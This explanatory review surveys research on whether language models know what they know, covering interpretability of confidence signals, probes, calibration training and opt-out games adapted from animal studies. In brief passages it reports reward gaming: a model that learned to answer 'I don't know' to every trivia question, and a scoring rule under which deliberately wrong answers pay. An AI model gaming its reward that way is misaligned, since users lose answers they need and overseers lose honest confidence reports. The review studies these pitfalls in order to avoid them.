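| Noising | Replace them with an average over many questions | Rating partly disrupted, most at layer 25 | Rating partly disrupted, after layer 30 |
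| Swapping | Replace them with those from another question | Rating moves towards that of the other question, most at layer 26 | Same effect, at later layers |

The order of the layers suggests the model forms its confidence at the line break and reads it out later at the colon. The same changes had no such effect at the token just after the line break. Steering, patching and noising also had no effect at the token just before the answer, although the activations there determine the answer's first token.

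The swap experiment tested whether the line break carried confidence or only the content of the answer. The researchers took the line-break activations from a question with a low confidence rating and put them into one with a high rating. The second question and its answer stayed the same, but the rating fell. In the opposite swap, it rose. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings also introduced unrelated content but did not produce these shifts.

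The line break therefore carries information that raises or lowers the rating even when it comes from a different question. The experiment does not show what this information represents. It could indicate that the original question was easy or that its answer was correct, since either signal could transfer in the same way.

To trace how information about confidence moves through the model, Kumaran and colleagues blocked particular tokens from drawing on others. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10 per cent of ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed up to 21 per cent, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20 per cent, at layers 22 to 28. So information about confidence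 seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

Most ratings did not change in these tests, so the model probably has other pathways too. In the original, longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the more than 100 tokens between them. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call this the dominant pathway, not the only one.

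Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar results, as did Gemma on mathematics and exam questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, patching and swapping again pointed to the token after the answer. Adding noise at that token had little effect, because the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

### First-order and second-order confidence

In a first-order account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. For a language model, that signal is token probability. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after the model has chosen it.

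Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Berlin" as Anna Keller's birthplace and 0.4 to "Königsberg". It answers "Berlin", and its first-order confidence is 0.5, higher than for any alternative. A second-order process could still compare "Berlin" with the question and rate it as probably wrong. People can similarly recognise that their guess is wrong when they fail to recall the answer.

In the experiments on verbal confidence, six measures of token probability together explained 10 per cent of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence for a second-order process that evaluates how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings were slightly worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of the extra variation that the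 activations explain may therefore reflect the model's rating habits rather than better evidence about the answer.

A second-order process could also help a model catch its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. The model accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers and rejected 32 per cent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent on the first attempt to 79.2 per cent on the second.

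Token probability did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Its AUROC was 0.48, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.74 for verbal confidence. A probe at the line break scored at least 0.89, although the instruction to check the answer came later in the prompt. These figures measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is correct, but they are good evidence that the verdict depends on more than token probability.

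Kumaran and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a purely first-order system could not detect its errors, because the chosen answer always has the highest confidence. A model that gives its best answer a probability of 0.3 could still conclude that the answer is probably wrong, even though it could not prefer a different one.

The rise in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the second attempt had a different prompt, which can itself change which answer is most probable. Random variation could not have caused the rise, since Gemma always gave its most probable answer.

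The activations contained only a little information about which errors Gemma could fix. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, a probe at the line break predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 whether the new answer would be right, compared with 0.48 for the model's stated confidence and token probabilities together.

### The gap between internal accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why the confidence models state is a poorer guide to their accuracy than the information in their activations. The study covered three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer. They trained another to predict the confidence the model would state,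 using activations from a prompt that asked it to rate its confidence without answering.

The two probes used almost perpendicular directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because the model fails to read out what it has already encoded.

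The two signals can be related even if their directions are perpendicular. Height and weight are perpendicular axes on a graph, but taller people tend to be heavier. Very different directions can also have the same effect. In the experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, steering along any of three directions, which were between 50 and 81 degrees apart, produced the same refusal openings.

The result also depends on the prompt and the method. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions from average activations instead of probes, the cosine similarity was +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating and −0.63 when it asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's ability to solve it. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model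 had written any reasoning, so the request to do both tasks was apparently enough to change the similarity.

They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence:

1. The probe reads the activations at the end of the question and estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly.
2. A table built from other questions shows how much steering usually produces that level of stated confidence.
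3. In a separate prompt that asks only for a rating, the researchers steer the model by that amount.

If the probe estimates 40 per cent for a question on which the model would normally state 90, the method steers the rating down towards 40. On mathematics problems, ECE fell by a factor of about 3 to 11:

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
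| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

This shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy and that steering can control stated confidence. The model may not have learned to use that information itself, since the probe supplies the estimate and steering makes the model repeat it. A developer who wanted only the estimate could show it to users directly.

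A model's overconfidence may come from a small part of its network. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with three billion parameters. When a model answered a question wrongly, the researchers replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one and asked for a confidence rating. In some cases, the model gave the correct answer a much lower rating than its own wrong answer. The researchers used these cases to find the parts of the model responsible for the higher rating.

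Most of the effect came from a few components in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 1 per cent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. On questions about people and things of varying fame, steering ten components reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama-3.2-3B. Lowering nearly every rating could also reduce ECE in an overconfident model, so these reductions do not show that the ratings distinguished correct answers from errors any better.

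### Signals that do not affect the answer

A feature that reliably accompanies errors may have no influence on the model's answers. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted exam questions by whether the model was right or wrong and whether the probabilities it gave the answer options were concentrated or spread out. The study then used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with errors, with uncertainty or with both, and set those features to zero.

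In Llama-3.1-8B, features associated only with errors had almost no effect on accuracy. Features associated only with uncertainty mattered more, and removing one of them lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. Removing 55 features associated with both reduced the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of its uncertainty, by 75 per cent, but raised accuracy only from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent.

Patel and colleagues call the features associated only with errors inert, but their test could have missed an important role. A signal that an answer is wrong could leave the model's choice of option unchanged but affect whether it declines to answer or how it rates the answer afterwards, and they measured neither of these effects. The category was also unstable, since only 7.5 per cent of these features in Llama stayed in it when the researchers used a less strict division between confident and uncertain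 answers.

### Do these mechanisms fit together?

The findings suggest that a model first recognises a name, which affects whether it attempts an answer, and then evaluates the answer after writing it. However, the evidence for the different steps comes from different models and prompts, and all the models are much smaller or older than today's best.

Familiarity could influence the later evaluation as well as the decision to answer, but it cannot fully explain the evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma 3 27B to check wrong answers that they had supplied. The model distinguished wrong answers from correct ones much more easily when the wrong answers were unrelated to the question (sensitivity, *d*′, of 5.08) than when they were plausible (2.57). For its own answers, *d*′ was 1.67. If the model had judged only by how familiar the question was, the plausibility of the answer would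 have made no difference. However, a plausible answer can still be wrong, and a model's own mistakes are usually answers that it finds plausible.

Miao and Ungar found that a model's stated confidence is detached from its accuracy, but their rating prompt told the model not to solve the problem, so it had no answer to evaluate. In the experiments with Gemma, which gave evidence for a stored evaluation, the model rated an answer that was already in the prompt. Both results may hold, because a model could be poor at predicting whether it will succeed but better at checking what it has written.

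Steering and swapping show that the stored evaluation affects the confidence rating, but not that the evaluation is accurate. Probes of such signals may detect whether an answer is correct or only whether the model recalled one successfully. The link to name recognition is also untested. Researchers could test it by strengthening the "known" feature on an unfamiliar name, keeping the answer fixed, and checking whether the activations at the line break and the later confidence rating change.

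## Can a model be trained to judge its knowledge, and what does it learn?

Training can make a model's confidence much more informative. Researchers ask the model questions with known answers, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and adjust its parameters to bring the two closer together. The model could improve by learning to use a general signal in its activations, which would help with any question. It could also learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which would help only with similar questions.

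### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues studied what models learn from such training. They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three kinds of multiple-choice question: academic exam questions, medical questions, and computer-generated sums such as 48,213 × 87. The models had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a probe on its last layer, to predict the original model's accuracy from a question and its options. Accuracy here meant the probability the original model gave to the correct option. The copy could no longer answer questions, so it was in effect a separate predictor built from the model. The researchers tested it on topics left out of its training, such as ophthalmology, skin and physiology for the medical questions.

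When Yax and colleagues asked the original models for a percentage, the answers had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. Some of the gain may come from the switch to a probe, which can often find information that a model does not state when asked.

### Accuracy or consistency?

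A correlation of 0.73 does not show what the trained copies were tracking. On medical questions, the estimate from Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option, right or wrong. Accuracy and consistency usually rise together, because a competent model that strongly favours one option is usually right. They separate when it strongly favours a wrong one:

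| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

An estimate that follows consistency is therefore high when accuracy is close to 0 or 1 and low in between, forming a U when plotted against accuracy. Yax and colleagues found this shape on the medical questions. The estimate was about right on questions that Qwen nearly always answered correctly, slightly too low on those in the middle, and far too high on many that Qwen nearly always got wrong. It never fell below 25 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing, although Qwen's accuracy was below that on many questions.

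On arithmetic, the estimate instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so it was low even for problems that Qwen confidently got wrong. This shows that training can teach a model to predict its confident errors, at least on questions very similar to those it trained on. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a single digit, and the training questions included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction.

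The arithmetic result has another possible explanation, which the experiment does not rule out. Training on 108,000 sums may have taught the copy enough arithmetic to work out which option was correct and recognise that the original model would choose a different one.

### What carries over to new subjects

Yax and colleagues tested each trained copy on all the question sets to see how the training transferred. The copies trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on academic and medical questions. Those trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency on every set, including arithmetic. Arithmetic questions therefore don't make a copy track accuracy unless it has trained on similar ones.

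The researchers then measured how close each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning to its 100 nearest training questions. The further a question was from them, the more the estimate followed consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of this correlation may come from the questions' subject, since the arithmetic questions are unusually similar to one another.

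Consistency was also the first thing the copies learned to follow. With more training on academic and medical questions, their estimates matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. The extra training had apparently taught them the original model's results on particular questions.

Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a probe on a middle layer to test whether consistency is easy to learn only because the last layer is used to compute the option probabilities. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the estimates still followed consistency on academic and medical questions. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy over consistency almost disappeared. The consistency signal is therefore available well before the model produces its output, while predicting accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

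### First-person and third-person self-knowledge

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. This property exists for any question, which would explain why the skill transfers. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, because the model learns from its past results how well it does on certain topics, much as an outside observer could. What it learns may not apply to other topics, just as, in their example, knowing someone's taste in films may not reveal their taste in food.

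Suppose a model always wrongly gives Anna Keller's birthplace as Berlin. First-person self-knowledge would make it confident, because its answer is stable. Third-person self-knowledge could make it doubtful, but only if it had been trained on similar questions that it got wrong, such as the birthplaces of other little-known chemists. So detecting a confident error would depend on the kind of self-knowledge that does not transfer.

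Yax and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable. A model learns from text that contains falsehoods, so it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. They cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in their perceptions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. However, that study defined consistency as the chance that a person would give the same answer again, not as how concentrated the probabilities were.

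Other evidence suggests that models can detect some errors without relying on consistency. In experiments by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B rejected some of its own wrong trivia answers, and token probability did not predict which ones. Gemma was judging answers it had already written, whereas Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction before the model answered. A model may be able to find a problem with an answer once it has the answer to examine.

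The results also come from fairly small models compressed to four bits per parameter. A larger model, or one that could reason in writing, might find evidence against its favoured option. Calling consistency tracking "first-person" assumes that a model gets the signal from its own state rather than from features of the question that an outsider could also use.

### Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence

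The copies in that experiment produced only a number, but a chatbot needs to give an answer and its confidence together. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to teach this to Gemma 3 4B, which by default states near-maximum confidence in almost every answer. Cacioli preregistered the method and the criteria for success before collecting the evaluation data.

The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for ten, and fine-tuned the model to write its most frequent answer followed by that confidence. Cacioli filtered out every question whose most frequent answer was wrong, because training on wrong answers might have made the model less accurate.

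The experiment failed. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low target confidence. Most of the remaining examples ended in "95 per cent", so the model could do well in training by always writing that number.

Cacioli then put the 893 questions back, which was not part of the original plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model stated 5 per cent confidence in about half its answers and 95 per cent in the rest. It was right on 22 per cent of the first group and 77 per cent of the second. These confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones well but were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.18. When Cacioli shuffled the target confidences among the questions before training, AUROC was only 0.501, so the improvement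 depended on matching each question with the right target.

The improvement carried over only weakly to exam questions on other subjects, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on those questions also appeared to rise from 54 to 77 per cent, but the model had changed the format of its answers, so the increase is hard to interpret. Accuracy on trivia still fell by 7.5 percentage points. All these results come from one training run on one small model.

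The paper describes the method as teaching the model its self-consistency, but the targets were based on how many answers were correct rather than how many matched. If the model wrongly answered "Berlin" to a question ten times, the target would be 5 per cent. The training therefore included confident errors, but Cacioli did not report how well the model recognised such errors on new questions.

Training on several subjects may help a model judge its knowledge of others. According to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on three sets of questions together improved both calibration and discrimination on separate tests of medical knowledge, legal reasoning and common misconceptions. The misconceptions test is the most relevant to confident errors, since its questions have popular false answers. However,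 the overall improvement could come mainly from questions on which the model was undecided.

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration without making a model much better at recognising its errors. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to Qwen2.5-3B. ECE fell from 0.733 to 0.021, but AUROC rose only from 0.601 to 0.640. The model had mostly learned to lower its confidence to match its average accuracy.

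### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the confidence the model states after reasoning. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*:

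*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives only 0.2. When the stated confidence matches the true probability *p*, the average reward is *p*², so the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. A logarithmic penalty, for example, has no upper limit. With that penalty, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, stated with 50 per cent confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The Brier penalty avoids this because it cannot exceed 1.

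Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs that might lack some or all of the information needed. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new reward left accuracy almost unchanged (62.1 versus 63.0 per cent). It reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

On six other sets of questions, training with the new reward raised average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68. Discrimination therefore transferred well, but ECE was 0.21, much higher than on the original task. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration on these sets worse, raising ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

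A model trained this way may partly have learned to judge whether the supplied paragraphs support its answer, which would not help when it has to recall a birthplace. Two of the six test sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, require recalled facts, but the averages do not show how much the model improved on those two, and they do not separate confident errors from hesitant ones. The reward penalises confident errors heavily, but a model can learn from that penalty to recognise new errors only if something in the question or its activations distinguishes them from right answers.

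### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Even a well-designed reward may have little effect if a model almost never states low confidence, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a confidence value that the model never produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses to mathematics problems.

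For a simplified model that chooses among fixed confidence values, the strength of the push towards value *i* is

π*ᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*).

Here π*ᵢ* is the probability that the model states value *i*, *uᵢ* is the expected reward for stating it, and *J* is the model's current average reward. If the model states 20 per cent confidence once in a thousand answers, the push towards that value is only a thousandth of *uᵢ* − *J*, even when 20 per cent is the best choice.

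When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward, its calibration improved, but its AUROC on the training task did not. Accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

They therefore added a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the success rate is 0.6, so the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model trains on the full range.

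They keep wrong responses in the training set but train the model only on the confidence in those responses, not on the reasoning or the answer. This avoids the problem that Cacioli's filter was meant to prevent and keeps the examples of low confidence.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets from other areas, mostly factual questions:

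| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Supervised preparation only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Damani's reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Preparation, then Damani's reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The preparation also improved calibration and discrimination with four other reinforcement learning methods. By itself, it made the model worse at separating right from wrong answers outside mathematics, even though calibration improved. A general reduction in confidence would have this effect. With both stages, AUROC rose by less than 0.06 outside mathematics, compared with 0.14 on mathematics. Most of what the model learned about recognising its errors was therefore specific to the kind of problem it was trained on.

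Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, in *CALIBER* (2026), trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On two unfamiliar question sets, one on science and one on trivia, this gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the best method that trained only one confidence estimate. Calibration was still less reliable on questions outside the training set.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own performance

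*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state the uncertainty implied by their own answers. The model writes a confidence after each sentence. The target for that confidence is how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers the same question repeatedly. The model's faithfulness score is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the target.

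The model also has to predict its faithfulness score. The accuracy of this prediction is

*Z* = 1 − (predicted score − actual score)².

In reinforcement learning of this type, the model writes several responses to the same question, and training strengthens those with above-average rewards. When a response is more faithful than average, Liu and colleagues multiply the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. For example, two equally faithful responses might each have an actual score of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.2. If the model predicts a score of 0.9 for the first, *Z* is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.4. If it predicts 0.2 for the second, *Z* is 0.51 and the advantage rises only to 0.30. Training therefore favours responses that the model judged accurately, but only among those that were more faithful than average.

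Liu and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten sets of questions, from trivia to advanced mathematics. On a scale where 1 means perfectly faithful confidence, training with the extra feedback raised Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.60 to 0.84. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models scored 0.51 and 0.77. The extra feedback improved on those scores by 63 per cent for Qwen but only 9 per cent for Llama.

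Both models scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on all ten sets, so the training carried over well to unfamiliar subjects. This fits the findings of Yax and colleagues, because the training mainly targets consistency, the signal that generalises. But a model that always answers "Berlin" would be perfectly faithful if it stated very high confidence, even if that answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues included smaller rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration, which could discourage such errors, but users cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats every time from faithful confidence alone.

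### Asking a question and asking whether the model knows

Park and colleagues trained models on pairs of prompts. One asks a trivia question, and the other asks whether the model knows the answer. The model sees each prompt separately, so it cannot base its judgement on an answer it has already written. It earns one point if its answer is right and another if its "yes" or "no" matches the result:

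| Answer | "Do you know the answer?" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 2 |
| Right | No | 1 |
| Wrong | No | 1 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 |

If a model is rewarded only for judging its knowledge correctly, and not for answering correctly, it can earn the full reward by saying it doesn't know and then answering wrongly. When Park and colleagues rewarded a model this way, it began to reply "I don't know" to every trivia question.

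They trained the models with an evolution strategy. The procedure makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters and scores each copy on pairs of prompts, so a single score can depend on both replies. It then moves the original model towards the changes that scored well. The evolution strategy worked better than the ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning they tried.

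To measure the judgements, Park and colleagues used type-2 *d*′:

type-2 *d*′ = *z*(share of "yes" when right) − *z*(share of "yes" when wrong)

The measure is 0 if the model says "yes" equally often whether it is right or wrong. On trivia, it rose from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5-3B, slightly above the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three commercial models tested. However, the measure does not adjust for how well a model performs the task. Claude answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly, and its few errors may have been harder to recognise.

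Qwen2.5-3B also improved on question sets that it had not trained on:

| Test | Type-2 *d*′ before | Type-2 *d*′ after | Judgements matching the result, before | Judgements matching the result, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training source) | 0.29 | 1.02 | 63% | 70% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.27 | 1.17 | 62% | 72% |
| NQ Open | 0.34 | 0.84 | 83% | 62% |
| WebQuestions | 0.19 | 0.60 | 64% | 56% |
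| School science | 0.25 | 0.39 | 43% | 76% |

The gain in type-2 *d*′ was largest on trivia from another source and smallest on school science. On NQ Open and WebQuestions, the model became better at telling questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its judgements matched its results less often. After training, it answered 23 per cent of the NQ Open questions correctly, so always saying "no" would have been right 77 per cent of the time. The model had apparently learned how often to say "yes" on trivia and kept saying it too often on harder questions. A smaller model trained only in English also improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, though by at most 0.21.

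The improvement also appeared with a different prompt, which told models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-3B's choice to answer or decline matched its ability to answer 78 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent. The model had not been trained with that prompt, so it had learned more than when to say "yes" to one question.

Park and colleagues then tested whether the models were relying on familiar names. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions and answers about invented events, then trained its self-judgement only on ordinary trivia. Type-2 *d*′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed at about 51 per cent. Familiarity from pretraining cannot explain the rise, because the events do not exist outside the dataset. With the two reinforcement learning methods, the model forgot nearly all the invented facts before its judgement improved.

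The experiment does not rule out that the model relied on familiarity from fine-tuning. The researchers had trained it on half of the invented questions, and it answered about half of the questions correctly. If the test included both halves, the model could have said "yes" to questions it recognised from training and "no" to the rest, without checking whether it could recall the answers. Comparing its judgements on remembered and forgotten answers within the training half would reduce this problem. To test for confident errors as well, researchers could teach a model false answers to some invented questions and true answers to others, repeating both equally often, and check whether its judgements distinguish them.

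## Do models act on what they know about their own knowledge?

A chatbot that writes "I'm not certain, but I think she was born in Königsberg" may not have assessed how well it knows the answer. Its training text contains many examples of people expressing doubt about half-remembered facts, so it can imitate them convincingly. Ackerman (2025) argues in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that this makes language models' reports about themselves especially untrustworthy.

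Ackerman therefore ignored what models said about their confidence and gave them choices they could make well only by using that confidence. If a model passes on the questions it would get wrong and answers the ones it would get right, it has some usable information about its own knowledge. The approach comes from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence.

### Animals that decline a test

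Researchers often let an animal choose between taking a memory test, which earns a large reward if it answers correctly, and skipping the test for a small guaranteed reward. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* explains that an animal should skip the difficult tests and take the easy ones if it can tell whether it remembers.

Robert Hampton used this design with rhesus macaques in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick out the same picture from several. On some trials it could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys matched pictures less accurately after longer delays and declined tests after long delays. When they could decline, however, they stayed accurate even after a long delay. A monkey that had only learned to decline after a long wait could not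 have done this, because the length of the wait does not show which pictures it has forgotten.

Other experiments are easier to explain without metacognition. Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a tone is high or low, and gets food for declining to answer. Tones in the middle are the hardest, so it gets more food by declining those. It could learn to decline middle tones the same way it learns to press one button for high tones and another for low ones, without any sense of doubt. Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models in *The comparative study of metacognition* to show that directly rewarding the decline response leaves the results open to this associative explanation.

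Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review several designs that make such learning harder or less useful:

- **Delayed feedback.** The animal receives its rewards and penalties only after a set of several trials, so it cannot easily link a reward to a particular stimulus.
- **New tasks.** The researchers test whether an animal that has learned to decline in one task also declines appropriately in another, where the old stimuli are absent.
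- **A separate choice.** An animal might decline simply because it feels no strong pull towards any answer. To prevent this, researchers offer the choice before the test appears, or let the animal bet on its answer afterwards. In one experiment with bets, monkeys chose a high-stakes icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Philosophers still dispute what this involves. An animal could respond to anxiety or an estimate of risk without being aware that it is uncertain. People may also use external cues to judge their own knowledge, so relying on them does not by itself rule out metacognition.

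### The Delegate Game

Ackerman adapted the opt-out test for 17 language models released between early 2024 and August 2025. The models answered difficult science questions and obscure factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. A baseline test showed which questions each model could answer.

In the Delegate Game, the prompt first shows the model 50 questions, its own answers to them, and which ones a simulated teammate got right. The model then either answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the number of questions the team gets right. The teammate's ability varies, so a model can't do well just by imitating how a typical person would respond to a hard question.

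A model could still delegate whatever looks difficult. Ackerman controlled for this with partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after removing what other variables can predict. With one such variable, the formula is

*r* = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

Suppose *x* is the decision to answer, *y* is whether the model's own answer would be right, and *z* is whether the question concerns a famous person. In the earlier example, the model could correctly give the birthplaces of 90 out of 100 famous scientists and 20 out of 100 local politicians. If it answers 90 of the questions about scientists and 10 of those about politicians, picked at random within each group, the correlation between its decisions and correctness is 0.56, which looks impressive. But fame has a correlation of 0.80 with the decisions and 0.70 with correctness. Their product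 is also 0.56, so the partial correlation, controlling for fame, is 0.

Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. Ackerman also controlled for human ratings of difficulty on the science questions and for the type of answer required on the factual ones. The models that return token probabilities, but not the others, were also asked what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. That estimate comes closest to a control for familiarity.

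In the baseline test, the highest partial correlation between a model's decisions and its correctness was 0.3. Many models had statistically significant results, but few did on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a demanding standard because a model can follow its internal confidence and still be wrong. In the baseline test, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared the models' decisions with the entropy of their answer probabilities on the multiple-choice questions. This comparison measures whether a model acts on its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty poorly predicts correctness. The partial correlation was close to 0.5 for the best model.

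The game also had a problem similar to one in animal studies, where an animal may decline a test because no answer attracts it. The model chose between the possible answers and "delegate" in a single step, so it could delegate merely because no single answer had a high probability. Ackerman tested some of the more successful models in a version where they first chose whether to answer, then saw the question again before answering. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

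Asking the models for their confidence gave worse results. In most cases, their stated confidence depended more on surface cues and less on entropy than their decisions in the game did. Even in the game, surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as entropy or correctness did. Models also misused these cues. Nearly 30 per cent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation marked questions on which the models were more accurate than usual. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were relatively good at them.

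Most models therefore gained little from having a choice. If a model and its teammate each answer half the questions correctly, the model could, with perfect self-knowledge, raise the team's accuracy to 75 per cent by keeping the questions it knows and delegating the rest. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than either member would have done alone. It gained 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual questions.

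### The Second Chance Game

A model might know that it can answer a question without knowing which answer it will give, much as a person can be sure they know a name but be unable to recall it. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether models can anticipate their own answers. The prompt repeats a question from the baseline test, states that the model's previous answer was wrong, and requests a different one. The prompt doesn't include the previous answer, and the claim that it was wrong is sometimes false. To avoid repeating that answer, the model has to work out what it would have said.

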